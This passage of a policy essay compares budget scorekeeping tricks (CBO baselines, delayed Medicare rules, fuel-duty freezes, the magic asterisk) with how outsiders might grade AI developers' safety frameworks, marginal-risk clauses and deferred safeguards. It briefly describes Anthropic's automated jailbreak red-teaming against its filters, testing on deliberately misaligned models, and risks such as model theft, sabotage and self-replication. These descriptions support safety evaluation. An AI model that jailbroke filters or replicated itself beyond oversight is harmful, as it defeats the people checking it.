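
A Medicare rule on drug rebates shows that the current-law baseline isn't always the honest one, despite what the tax bill might suggest. Drug makers pay rebates to the middlemen who manage prescription plans for Medicare, the federal health programme for older people. In 2019 the first Trump administration proposed to restrict those rebates. CBO estimated that the rule would increase federal spending by $177 billion over ten years. Because the rule might never be adopted, CBO gave it a 50% chance and put $89 billion in its baseline. CBO included the full cost after the administration made the rule final in November 2020.

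The rule never took effect. A court order first delayed it to 2023, and Congress then found that any law postponing it further counted as a saving, because the baseline included the cost of a rule that was about to start. The National Taxpayers Union's *A Timeline of the Medicare Rebate Rule Budget Gimmick* gives CBO's figures.

| Law or draft | New start date for the rule | Saving in CBO's score |
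|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure act, November 2021 | 2026 | $50.8 billion |
| Gun-safety act, June 2022 | 2027 | $20.9 billion |
| Inflation Reduction Act, draft of July 2022 | never | $122.2 billion through 2031 |

The final Inflation Reduction Act delayed the rebate rule to 2032 instead of repealing it, to satisfy the Byrd rule, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *White House Should Repeal Drug Rebate Rule*. The delay covered the same years as the $122 billion saving in the draft, so Congress claimed roughly $194 billion in savings across the three laws. Throughout, the government had "never spent a dime on the rebate rule", as KFF Health News' *2+2=?* pointed out when Congress was considering the first delay. The delay to 2032 also left the rule on the books, so a future Congress could postpone it again.

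CBO's arithmetic was correct, because the rule was law and repealing it would lower spending below what the law required. But the baseline was misleading, because almost nobody expected the rule to take effect. The National Taxpayers Union suggests discounting the saving each time Congress delays the same rule, until a further delay counts as no saving. CBO already does something similar with nuclear waste fees, keeping half of them in its baseline even though the government has stopped collecting them.

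AI developers can obtain a saving of this kind by comparing a product with a dangerous version they never meant to sell. Suppose a company reports that its filters block 95% of the harmful answers its model would otherwise give. That figure is a fair measure of the filters but a poor measure of how much safer the release has made the world, because the company would probably not have released the model without them. A grader who gave full credit for the 95% would be rewarding the company for cancelling something that was never going to happen. The sensible comparison is with no release, or with the models people could already use.

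### Risk measured against competitors

Developers have built that last comparison into their frameworks as *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds beyond what other available models already pose. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let the whole industry weaken its standards over time.

The clauses differ in how they account for competitors. Meta's 2025 framework tests whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Read literally, if two companies train equally dangerous models, only the first to be released meets that test, because it is already available when the second comes out. Google DeepMind applies similar reasoning to safeguards in its 2025 framework. It considers some of them worth much less to society unless other developers adopt them too, and leaves open whether it will adopt them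 if others don't. Both companies revised their frameworks in April 2026, so a grader would need to check whether this wording is still there.

Anthropic's earlier policies had a footnote that applied if competitors did not match its safeguards. It rested on the same reasoning, that if a rival was already endangering the world, Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would be small. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) describes the old policy as a promise to bring the company's risk down to acceptable levels "without regard to" what other developers did. That description is too generous, because the footnote did take other developers into account.

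The current version is more open about the comparison. If Anthropic concludes that the industry's overall risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publicly explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how that affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate group of trustees, must explicitly approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

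This arrangement is better than the Senate's in one respect, because executives need other people's permission to use the favourable baseline. But Anthropic decides whether the industry's risk is high and whether the argument played a major role, and its board has a duty to the company. An outsider who disagreed with either judgement could object only after publication, perhaps without seeing the redacted parts.

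### Why a fixed standard can punish the careful firm

Developers have a serious argument for taking competitors into account. Anthropic describes a collective action problem in which one company pauses to improve its safeguards while the others carry on. The companies with the weakest protections then set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but seems likely enough to prepare for. This argument was behind its decision to drop its pause commitment.

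An invented example shows how the argument can be right. A careful firm and a careless one each serve 10 million people. The careful firm's product carries one unit of risk per million users and the careless firm's carries four, so the total is 50 units. Only the careful firm has promised to meet a fixed standard, and it withdraws its product to comply. All its customers move to the careless firm, and the total rises to 80.

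This reasoning depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that customers switch to something worse instead of waiting or using an older model. The second is that risk grows with the number of users, which may be roughly true of misuse by customers but is much less true of theft or sabotage. A second company with weak security gives thieves another chance to steal a dangerous model, however few customers it has.

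Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that its systems add relatively little risk, given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" is a problem because other companies can use the same argument and count Anthropic's models among the unavoidable risks. Each company may be unable to stop the others, so each company's statement could be true on its own, even though the companies could avoid much of the risk by acting together.

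Anthropic acknowledges this by recommending that third parties govern all the relevant developers, and by making some promises conditional on competitors. If it is clearly in the lead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will match or exceed them, delaying if necessary. The policy makes no comparable promise to delay in a close race where at least one competitor lacks strong safety measures, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other circumstances. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation applies.

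### How a ten per cent test lets risk rise by 77%

A relative test that looks strict can still fail if each company's baseline is the other company's latest decision. Suppose companies A and B both start at a risk level of 100, and each considers a new model acceptable if its risk is no more than 10% above the other company's. They take turns, and each uses its full allowance.

| Step | Firm | New risk level | Above the other firm | Above the starting level |
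|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | A | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | B | 133 | 10% | 33% |
| 4 | A | 146 | 10% | 46% |
| 5 | B | 161 | 10% | 61% |
| 6 | A | 177 | 10% | 77% |

After *n* steps the level is 100 × 1.1<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 177 after six and more than 200 after eight. Every step passed the test, and each firm could truthfully report that it had added only a little to the risk its rival already posed. If the two firms' risks add up, the public's total exposure rose from 200 to 338 after six steps. A fixed limit of 110 would have allowed firm B's first move but not firm A's.

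The example shows what a relative test permits, not what companies have done. It assumes that firms use the whole allowance every time, and nobody can measure catastrophic risk to within 10%. A relative test could also raise standards. If each firm promised to be 10% safer than the other, the level would fall to 53 after six steps. Anthropic has made a mild commitment in this direction. If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to do so, though it won't necessarily delay a model in the meantime. A grader who looks only at the gap between firms can't tell whether standards are rising or falling, because the gap is 10% in both cases.

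### Comparing with a fixed date

The obvious protection is to keep one point of comparison fixed. Anthropic already does this in its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches that threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading specialist they would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of "a world with access only to the best AI models as of 2023". If a competitor releases a model that can replace the specialist, and Anthropic's next model can too, Anthropic's model will still cross the threshold, though it might not under a literal "uniquely enable" test.

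Another threshold in the same policy shows how easily a fixed baseline can change. An earlier version compared the speed of AI progress with its pace from 2018 to 2024. Under version 3.4, progress crosses the threshold if it is twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has observed without significant help from AI. The second rate comes from history, but the first is Anthropic's own projection. The July 2026 revision also addressed the case where AI tools speed up research dramatically while other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, which is meant to detect the start of runaway acceleration. That purpose is defensible, but a budget scorekeeper would compare progress with AI tools to progress without them, just as CBO compares spending with and without a bill. By that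 method, the tools would have had a very large effect.

Fixed dates have drawbacks too. The 2023 comparison becomes less useful each year as a guide to what a release will change. If anyone can already download a model with a dangerous ability, withholding a similar one may protect nobody, and a grader who compared both releases only with 2023 would make the second look as consequential as the first. CBO has the same difficulty with its frozen baseline, which it had to replace when the pandemic struck. An AI grader should also be able to replace a reference date, as long as it announces the change and reports results against both dates for at least one round. Otherwise a new date could remove years of accumulated risk from the results, as the current-policy baseline removed the cost of the tax cuts from the score.

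Most companies would first have to state a fixed level of acceptable risk. All twelve frameworks in SaferAI's study score below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit tolerance is valuable partly because it makes any later weakening visible.

### Publishing both comparisons

Graders would do better to require results against both a fixed baseline and a relative one, drawn from the same tests and reported together. To see what a reader would gain, suppose a grader gives novices a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task and records the share of the steps they complete.

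| Help available to the novices | Steps completed |
|---|---|
| Best models of 2023 | 10% |
| Best competing model today | 38% |
| The new model | 40% |

The new model adds two points to what a competitor already offers and 30 points to what was available in 2023. If the company published only the first figure, it would appear to have done almost nothing. If it published only the second, it would appear to have caused the whole increase, although other developers had already contributed 28 of the 30 points. If the next firm's model reaches 42%, its relative figure will again be two points, but its fixed figure will be 32, so readers will be able to see a drift that they would miss from the relative figure alone.

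The relative figure helps show whether a single company would reduce harm by holding back, while the fixed figure shows how far the whole industry has moved. The fixed figure matters more to a legislator deciding whether to regulate every company. The developers' argument about competition concerns what one company should do, so it gives them no reason to withhold the fixed figure. A company can publish a large increase since 2023 and still explain why it thinks a release is justified. Anthropic partly accepts this in its policy, which requires its risk reports to assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and to acknowledge when that risk is significant, even if the company's marginal contribution is small.

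The comparison with CBO is weaker when it comes to measurement. Anyone could convert one score of the tax bill into the other by adding or subtracting about $3.8 trillion, because both were in dollars and based on a published list of provisions. Graders can't convert scores of AI risk this way. They can test a competitor's public model, but not the unreleased models and internal safeguards that a full marginal analysis would depend on. The relative figure will therefore often be less reliable than the absolute one, and a grader should say which competing models it tested and when.

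Somebody also has to decide, before the results arrive, which figure counts. Graham's baseline was public and CBO labelled it clearly, but he chose it after the bill's sponsors knew they needed it. A framework could avoid this by setting its reference date and fixed limit in advance, and stating who may approve a release that exceeds the limit on the ground that competitors are no safer. The company could still proceed, but its grade should record that it broke the fixed limit and show the relative figure as the company's reason.

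## How should promises that take effect later be counted?

Legislators can improve a bill's score by pushing costs past the end of the budget window. They can also schedule an unpopular saving for a later year, count it now and cancel it before it begins. AI safety frameworks have no budget window, but developers also put things off by committing to safeguards that they will design later. A grader has to decide how much credit to give such a commitment now.

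### How the calendar changes a score

The simplest trick is to move a payment by a few days. The US fiscal year ends on 30 September, and in 2001 Congress moved the deadline for a corporate tax instalment from 17 September to 1 October. That shifted about $33 billion in revenue from fiscal 2001, which had a large surplus, to fiscal 2002, when the government needed it more. Companies owed the same tax, and the ten-year total didn't change. A shift like this changes the total only if it moves a payment across the end of the ten-year window. If Congress delays a $10 billion government payment from the last day of year 10 to the first day of year 11, the plan shows a $10 billion saving, although the government gains only a day's interest.

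Congress used an expiry date on a much larger scale in the same 2001 law, the first of President George W. Bush's tax cuts. The whole law was due to lapse on 31 December 2010, nine months before the budget window closed, and its official cost was $1.35 trillion. The expiry date satisfied the Byrd rule's ban on adding to deficits after the window, and it also reduced the official cost in the final year. Few people expected everything in the law to lapse. Congress renewed the cuts for two years in December 2010 and made most of them permanent in January 2013. It used expiry dates again in the 2017 tax cuts, and these led to the dispute over baselines in 2025.

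CLASS, a voluntary long-term care insurance scheme in the 2010 health reform, had the opposite timing, because members had to pay premiums for five years before they could claim. For most of the first decade, money would come in and little would go out. CBO estimated that CLASS would reduce deficits by $70 billion through 2019, about half of the $143 billion it credited to the whole health package. In 2009 it had warned that the scheme would start adding to deficits in the decade after 2029. CLASS never enrolled anyone. The law required the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, to show that the scheme could stay solvent for 75 years, and in October 2011 she announced that she saw no viable way to do so. Congress repealed CLASS in January 2013.

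A 1997 law tied Medicare's fees for doctors to the growth of the economy and called for cuts when spending exceeded a target. Fees fell by about 5% in 2002, but Congress overrode every later cut, in 17 laws. Each override looked fairly cheap because CBO's baseline assumed that the full cut would take effect as soon as the override expired. By 2015 the pending cut had reached 21%. Congress scrapped the formula that April, in a law that CBO expected to add $141 billion to deficits by 2025.

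The British equivalent has run for longer. Fuel duty is a fixed number of pence per litre, so it has to rise every year to keep pace with inflation, and successive governments have said that it will. The OBR's *Fuel duties* shows that ministers cancelled 15 inflation rises in a row, from January 2013 to April 2026. In 2022 they also cut the rate by 5p for twelve months, and they have kept extending the cut. The November 2025 Budget set out three steps to restore the 5p by March 2027. Eleven months later the government extended the cut again, until July (Rhodes, 2026, *Mr Healey extends Car Tax freeze with 5p fuel duty until July*).

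The OBR can consider only the government's stated policy, so its forecasts have to include the planned rises in fuel duty. Each freeze therefore looks mostly temporary. The OBR put the cost of the November 2025 freeze at £2.4 billion in the following year but only £0.9 billion in the medium term, according to GB News' *Budget 2025* (2025). The later figure is probably smaller because the forecast assumed the 5p cut would be reversed. But the OBR puts the total cost of all the freezes from 2010–11 to 2026–27 at £120 billion, according to Business Motoring's *Autumn Budget 2025* (2025).

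These cases involve two different problems. With the tax instalment, the expiring cuts and CLASS, anyone who looked past the cutoff date could find the missing money. With doctors' pay and fuel duty, it is unclear whether the scheduled change will ever happen, and looking further ahead doesn't settle that.

### A saving that starts in year eight

Suppose a plan costs $5 billion a year from year 1 and saves $20 billion a year from year 8. Over ten years it costs $50 billion and saves $60 billion, so it scores as a net saving of $10 billion. But for the first seven years it only costs money, and a new Congress could repeal the savings before they start.

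| What happens to the savings | Saved by year 10, $ billion | Spent by year 10, $ billion | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| They start in year 8, as planned | 60 | 50 | Saves 10 |
| They start one year late | 40 | 50 | Costs 10 |
| They start two years late | 20 | 50 | Costs 30 |
| Congress repeals them before year 8 | 0 | 50 | Costs 50 |

A one-year delay would turn the saving into a cost, and so would a modest risk of repeal. If there is a 5% chance each year that Congress repeals the savings, they have only a 70% chance of surviving until year 8, and the expected result over ten years is a cost of about $10 billion.

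A longer window would make this plan look better, because it would include a net saving of $150 billion in the second decade. All of that saving depends on the same unpopular measure staying in force. For CLASS, though, a longer window would have shown the problem.

### How well the defences have worked

CBO considers effects beyond the budget window, but only briefly. Its cost estimates state whether a bill would increase direct spending or deficits in any of the four decades that follow. CBO's *H.R. 9466, AI Development Practices Act of 2024* (2024) covers a bill that would have had the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop voluntary guidelines for AI. CBO estimated that the bill would not increase direct spending or deficits in any of the four decades beginning in 2035. The institute would have needed one extra employee, at a cost of $1 million over five years. CBO listed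 that cost separately and left it out of the bill's effect on the deficit, because a later Congress would have to provide the money.

Brief answers are reasonable, since nobody can estimate spending in the 2060s with much confidence. CBO can use them to warn legislators about a scheme like CLASS, but it did so in 2009 and Congress passed the scheme anyway, with the $70 billion counted. The Byrd rule has more force, because waiving it takes 60 senators. Yet it is also the main reason the 2001 tax cuts had an expiry date. Congress complied with the rule by passing a law it was likely to change before the later decades arrived.

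Congress has also acted against some timing shifts. Under the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010, the official tally of new laws ignores any gain from delaying a payment from the last counted year to the next, or from moving a tax from that next year into the last counted one. This rule covers the $10 billion trick described above, but not a tax cut that expires after eight years or a saving that begins in the ninth, because those change policy as well as dates. The tally has had little effect. It was supposed to trigger automatic spending cuts when new laws added to deficits, but in its first fifteen years Congress prevented every cut by exempting laws or clearing the tally.

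Scorekeepers' most informative defence has been a second projection based on what legislators usually do. In March 2010 Representative Paul Ryan asked CBO what would happen if Congress passed the health reform together with a separate bill to cancel the doctors' pay cuts. CBO answered that the combination would add $59 billion to deficits over ten years, although the reform alone would reduce them. The OBR can't build doubts about fuel duty into its main forecast, but Parliament requires it to report risks. In November 2025 it warned that if rates did not change, revenue would be £3.6 billion a year lower than forecast on average from 2027–28 to 2030–31, or about £14 billion in all.

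These warnings were accurate but changed little. Congress passed the health reform without the doctors' pay bill, and British ministers kept cancelling fuel duty rises. A fall in cost explains the 2015 repeal of the doctors' pay formula better than CBO's projections do. Health spending had slowed, and between 2012 and 2013 CBO cut its estimate of the cost of freezing doctors' pay for ten years from about $300 billion to about $140 billion. Still, an alternative projection gives readers a figure to compare with later events, and AI graders could copy the practice with little effort.

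### Safeguards that nobody has designed yet

Developers often defer the design of a safeguard as well as its start date. Stelling and colleagues found that companies tend to commit to "developing" safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. For the danger that a model escapes human control, most frameworks describe open research directions. The researchers acknowledge that this may be pragmatic given how uncertain the technology is, but it limits what outsiders can assess before the danger arrives. The lack of detail also makes a broken promise harder to measure. When Congress cancelled a 21% cut in doctors' pay, the size of the broken promise was clear because a formula had set the figure.

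A promise without a number can later be dropped, as happened with Anthropic's higher safety levels. The company's first policy, in 2023, arranged its protections into increasingly strict AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and the company committed to define the tests for each new level by the time it had developed models at the level below. It dropped that commitment on 31 March 2025 because dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

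Less than two months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected at ASL-3. The tests for ASL-4 would have been due at that point. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company's version-history page did not highlight the change, although a marked-up PDF linked from that page discussed it.

The episode only partly resembles the repeal of a saving just before it starts. In the same revision, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes and gave more detail on the safeguards it would need if AI began to automate AI research. So it did some of the work that the old commitment was meant to bring about, under a different structure.

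The promised ASL-4 protections lasted longer, but they had still never been "clearly defined", as Williams and Freund put it, when Anthropic removed them in February 2026, so no one can work out how much protection the public lost. A grader who had given credit for ASL-4 would have spent more than two years rewarding Anthropic for a standard it had not yet written. Anthropic now considers it "overly rigid" to list the controls that future models will need, and prefers to describe the safety argument that a developer should be able to make.

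### Anthropic's Roadmap after eight months

Anthropic replaced the higher levels with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals with target dates. The policy describes them as "not hard commitments" but goals against which the company will "openly grade" its progress. These goals are weaker than a law that takes effect later, because Anthropic can revise them by editing a web page, while Congress has to vote to repeal a law. But the company logs its changes and keeps the original wording in *Previous goals*, so outsiders can compare what it promised with what it did.

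The log shows eight original goals. The verdicts in the last column are Anthropic's own, as of its update of 19 October 2026.

| Goal set in February 2026 | Target date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Met, with two projects |
| Write an internal report on keeping customer data | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Met, according to an update of 8 July |
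| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October |
| Outdo outside testers at getting past the filters | 1 January 2027 | Met early, on 6 October |
| Investigate attacks automatically | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Keep and analyse central records of AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Complete most of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open, with two areas added |

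On 2 April Anthropic announced that it had "achieved two of the goals" by launching research projects and writing a report on customer data. The company had promised to do both, so it kept its word, but neither made a model any safer that day. The report led to no new public goal. In May Anthropic said that it was carrying out a major project on customer data and that a public deadline would not help.

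Anthropic then gave the research projects their own goals. One was to work out what its systems would look like under extreme security, starting with an inventory of the necessary parts and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. That was due on 15 May, but ten days before the deadline Anthropic moved it to 30 September so that staff could concentrate on more immediate security work. In October it reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components". It had made the inventory and built prototypes, but had paid less attention to physical security, which the project was also meant to cover.

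The other project was a prototype of "provable inference", a way to prove that an output came from a particular model and not from a version altered by an attacker. Anthropic says it built the prototype and now signs all its internal model traffic. It renamed the project "inference verification" because it thinks there are several ways to achieve the same assurance. The signing appears to be a real safeguard in daily use. But the original goal included the word "provably", so a grader should ask whether the finished system meets that standard.

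The Roadmap's clearest success is its goal of getting past the filters. Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into giving help that its filters should block. It set out to build an internal method that would match or beat everything those outsiders found. In 24 comparisons, covering eight questions and three generations of filters, the resulting automated system matched the best human submission once and beat it 23 times, taking a day or two where people had taken weeks or months.

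That is strong evidence, even though Anthropic judged the contest itself and has not yet published a fuller account. The contest covered filters for biological weapons, while the goal also mentioned chemical weapons. A better way of finding holes protects people only once the company has closed them.

Anthropic retired its goal on Claude's constitution, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave, 18 days after the target date, while it considered which alignment goals would work best. Before that, it had kept the public text up to date and used it in assessing its models. It had also tested its safety arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though "not as extensively as we had intended". It had checked a sample of its training data against the constitution, found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and stopped checking routinely. The status "retired" is accurate,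 but it doesn't show that Anthropic met some parts of the goal as originally worded and missed at least one.

Anthropic had also changed part of this goal in July. It had promised to update the public constitution within 90 days of a relevant internal update. Under the new wording, the 90 days begin when the company deploys a model trained on the updated text. This moves the deadline later, which a budget scorekeeper would call a timing shift. A grader should record it as a change to the promise, even though Anthropic called it a clarification and it may be what the company always meant.

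Two of the open goals fall due on 1 January 2027. One of them is the central records, which Anthropic's policy calls for when AI can dramatically speed up AI research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company stated in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met this threshold, based on what it expects from future models. That was about seven weeks before the safeguard's target date. The gap may not matter much, since Anthropic doesn't think its newest released model has crossed the threshold, but it shows how technology can advance too quickly for a target date that looked prudent when the company chose it.

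In October Anthropic added two policy goals. The first is to publish, by 15 December, a proposal on outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. The second is to publish, by 15 January, either a proposal on controlling the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), already outlines legislation on both subjects. A grader could decide now what would satisfy the first goal, because Anthropic has said the proposal will cover how governments can support evaluators' funding, access and independence. Setting a fair test would be harder after the company had declared that a particular document met the goal.

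### When the early promise was wrong

Developers can reasonably object to demands for early detail because a safeguard specified years ahead may turn out to be the wrong one. Anthropic's first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a trigger for stronger protections. A year later, the company concluded that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify ASL-3 protections. It had also promised to test its models every three months, but found that frequent testing took time away from designing better tests. By the company's account, a grader who held it to the original schedule would have rewarded worse testing.

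Predictions about safeguards can also be too pessimistic. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated computer networks would be feasible within the next year or two. By October it was planning to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". A detailed security plan written in May might have left out a measure the company now thinks is feasible.

But a company can give the same reply when it simply finds a promise inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of xAI's framework. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. xAI may have had a good reason, but it didn't publish one, and without a log of changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company learned something or just backed out. Anthropic does much better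 here because it keeps a log, even though some of the log's labels are generous.

Developers can often avoid the problem by committing to a result and leaving the method open. Anthropic did this with its goal on jailbreaks. It used the combined findings of its outside testers as the standard, and said that it had a technical path in mind but that progress would be hard to predict. It could have changed its method completely without weakening the promise. Legislators have the same freedom when they replace an unwise spending cut with another of equal size. This won't work for dangers where nobody yet knows how to measure success. In those cases, the honest course is to say that the safeguard doesn't exist and to accept no credit for it.

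### What should count today

A grader can apply these lessons by sorting every commitment according to whether it is in force, has a date, or has neither.

| Commitment | What it needs | How it counts | Example from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Evidence that it works on the day of grading | Counts towards the main grade | Signing of internal model traffic |
| Dated promise | A deadline and a test, kept in their original wording | Goes on a separate list and earns nothing until the company delivers | Automated attack investigations, due 1 January 2027 |
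| Undated promise | Nothing further | Appears as an intention and earns nothing | Running models in isolated environments |

When a deadline arrives, the grader checks the promise against its original wording and marks it met, partly met or missed. If the company changes the date or the test beforehand, the grader keeps both versions on the list with the company's reason. If the company postpones the same promise twice, the grader moves that promise to the undated group. Two is an arbitrary number, but more than a decade ago a similar limit would have stopped anyone from counting on British fuel duty rises.

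This rule is stricter than CBO's, which counts a future spending cut in full once it is law. The difference is justified because an enacted cut happens unless Congress stops it, whereas a company still has to build a safeguard it has promised voluntarily. Even so, giving no credit will sometimes be unfair. In 1983 Congress voted to raise the full retirement age for Social Security from 65 to 67, starting with people who turned 62 in 2000. The increases took effect on schedule, and a scorekeeper who had ignored them would have been wrong. The list of dated promises should therefore appear beside the main grade, so readers can see what a company has planned and how often it has kept past promises.

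The list also shouldn't penalize companies for publishing plans. If missed dates lowered the main grade, companies would be safest promising nothing, and Anthropic would score worse than a rival that has never set itself a deadline. A missed promise should therefore count against a company's delivery record but not affect its grade for working safeguards. A company with no dated promises would have nothing in its delivery record, and readers shouldn't take that as evidence that it keeps its promises.

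## How should vague thresholds and unspecified measures be counted?

A promise with a deadline is still impossible to grade if nobody can tell what would count as breaking it. Budget scorekeepers face this problem when a plan claims savings without naming what it will cut, and they refuse to score those savings. They also face it when a law says that an official "may" do something, but in that case they estimate what the official is likely to do. AI graders can safely copy the refusal. The estimate is harder to copy, because a company that writes "may" in its own framework also decides what it will do.

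### The magic asterisk

Early in 1981 David Stockman, President Reagan's budget director, was trying to cut taxes, raise defence spending and still balance the budget by 1984. These plans left a gap, which the draft budget filled with $44 billion of "future savings to be proposed". Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, said he was tempted to mark the sum with a "magic asterisk", then did so because he saw no other choice, according to The Hill's *Has the magic asterisk returned as budgetary gimmick?* (2025). The Nation's *Stockman Returneth* puts the savings at $40 billion. Baker's phrase became a nickname for *unspecified savings*, which a plan counts without specifying the cuts.

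CBO included unspecified savings in its own projections that year. It expected the deficit to fall from about $65 billion in fiscal 1982 to about $50 billion in fiscal 1984, assuming that Congress followed a budget resolution with "still-unspecified spending cuts" in the last two years. The actual 1984 deficit was about $185 billion, though a deep recession explains much of the difference. CBO had disclosed the assumption beside the forecast, but anyone who saw only the $50 billion figure quoted would have missed it.

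In April 2025 Congress adopted a budget resolution that instructed the House Energy and Commerce Committee to find $880 billion in savings, without saying where. The Hill argued that only Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, was big enough to supply them. Moderate Republicans feared cuts that would hurt their constituents, while conservatives wanted deeper ones. Leaving the programme unnamed probably made it easier for both groups to vote for the resolution, which passed the House 216 to 214.

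The 2025 target was less misleading than Baker's asterisk in one respect. Reagan's budget could not reach its promised balance without the $44 billion, whereas the committee still had to turn its $880 billion target into a bill. The target showed only what Congress wanted until May, when the committee published a text with large savings from Medicaid and CBO could estimate what the provisions would do.

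### No score is different from a score of zero

In June 2011 Paul Ryan, who chaired the House Budget Committee, asked CBO's director, Douglas Elmendorf, about a plan that President Obama had outlined in a speech that April. Obama claimed it would reduce deficits by $4 trillion over 12 years. According to the House transcript, Elmendorf replied, "We do not estimate speeches", and said that CBO needed much more specificity. He gave the plan no estimate, which is different from estimating that it would save nothing, and he did not judge whether Obama would have delivered the savings.

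Unspecified measures make it hard to calculate a total. CBO didn't score every proposal in President Biden's budget for 2025, and therefore gave no totals for spending, revenue, deficits or debt, according to American Action Forum's *Highlights of CBO's Estimate of the President's FY 2025 Budget* (2024). CBO reported only that the proposals it could analyse would reduce deficits by $1.4 trillion over ten years, with $4.0 trillion in savings and $2.6 trillion in costs. Someone grading AI safety commitments could similarly grade those they can assess and list the others alongside.

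The grader has to report which clauses it left ungraded, though. A legislator usually needs a score to move a bill, so CBO's refusal to give one puts pressure on the sponsor to supply details, but a developer can sell its models without a grade. If a grader silently dropped every unclear clause and averaged the rest, a company could raise its grade by making its weakest commitments too vague to grade.

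### When an official has a choice

CBO must score a committee's bill even when the wording is loose. It has to produce a single figure, and it takes the text as written, whatever Congress intended. CBO's guide to uncertainty in its estimates (2025) describes a 2019 bill that ordered the Department of Education to study the physical condition of all American public schools but didn't specify how. After talking to experts, CBO assumed that the department would combine existing data with surveys and inspections at a sample of schools. Extensive site visits would have cost more.

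Another bill from 2019 dealt with medical care for Native Americans in tribal and federal detention centres. The Indian Health Service, which would have had to carry it out, thought the bill could require much more care than the agency was already providing. CBO thought the bill only settled which clinics were responsible for people from outside the local area, and estimated no significant cost. The bill's actual cost depended on which interpretation was right.

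Sometimes scorekeepers don't know whether an official will act at all. In a letter to the chairman of the House Budget Committee, CBO (2007) explained how it treats such actions in its baseline.

| How likely the action looks | What CBO counts | Example from 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear that it will happen | The full effect | Letting farmers re-enrol in a land conservation programme |
| Unlikely | Nothing | Letting farmers leave that programme without a penalty |
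| Quite uncertain | Typically half the effect | New limits on how states fund their share of Medicaid |

CBO makes these judgements from public statements, past behaviour and informal conversations with agency staff. Suppose an agency is considering a rule that would save $10 billion, and CBO can't tell whether the agency will issue it. CBO would typically put $5 billion of savings in the baseline. A bill requiring the rule would score as saving the other $5 billion, and a bill forbidding it would score as costing $5 billion. If the agency issued the rule in full, CBO would update the baseline, and a bill requiring the rule would score as saving nothing, while a bill forbidding it would score as costing $10 billion.

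CBO assumes a 50 percent probability by convention when it doesn't know what an agency will do, and it uses few other probabilities in such cases. If the agency either issues the full rule or does nothing, the $5 billion estimate will be off by $5 billion. The estimate is still more useful than assuming the whole saving or none of it, because some errors will cancel out across many uncertain actions.

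### When a cost depends on an event

CBO also uses averages when nobody controls the outcome. A 2023 railway safety bill would have created a fund to reimburse communities for responding to spills of hazardous materials. CBO expected about 80 spills a year at an average cost of about $230,000, which implies $18.4 million a year before any payments by the companies responsible. Most spills would cost less than the average, and a few could cost several times more.

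An estimate based only on the average outcome can be wrong when a programme has a *trigger*, a stated condition that is supposed to set off a stated action. Suppose the government promises to pay farmers the difference whenever the price of a crop falls below $4.00 a bushel, and the harvest is a billion bushels. Three prices are equally likely: $3.50, $4.10 and $4.70. The government pays nothing at the average price of $4.10, so an analyst who used only that price would score the programme as free. But the government pays $500 million if the price is $3.50, and a one-in-three chance of that makes the expected cost about $167 million. CBO's *Estimating the Cost of One-Sided Bets* (2020) explains that the agency avoids this mistake by weighting a range of outcomes by their probabilities.

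A capability threshold is also a trigger. A company that expects its next model to fall just short of a dangerous level may still need the stronger safeguards, because its forecast could be wrong. Stelling and colleagues recommend safety margins below each threshold for this reason.

CBO's 50% convention is much less suitable for the word "may" in a framework. When Congress writes that an official may act, it leaves the choice to the official, whereas a developer that writes "may" in its own framework leaves the choice to itself. If a grader gave half credit for every "may", a company could earn credit for sentences that commit it to nothing, and it would have a reason to write more of them.

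Half credit would also understate the difference in risk. Suppose a company's model has a 20% chance of crossing a dangerous threshold this year. Suppose also that, if it does, the company has a 90% chance of pausing if it has written "we will pause" and a 50% chance if it has written "we may pause."

| Wording | Credit for the promise | Chance of crossing the threshold without a pause |
|---|---|---|
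| "We will pause" | 90% | 20% × 10% = 2% |
| "We may pause" | 50% | 20% × 50% = 10% |

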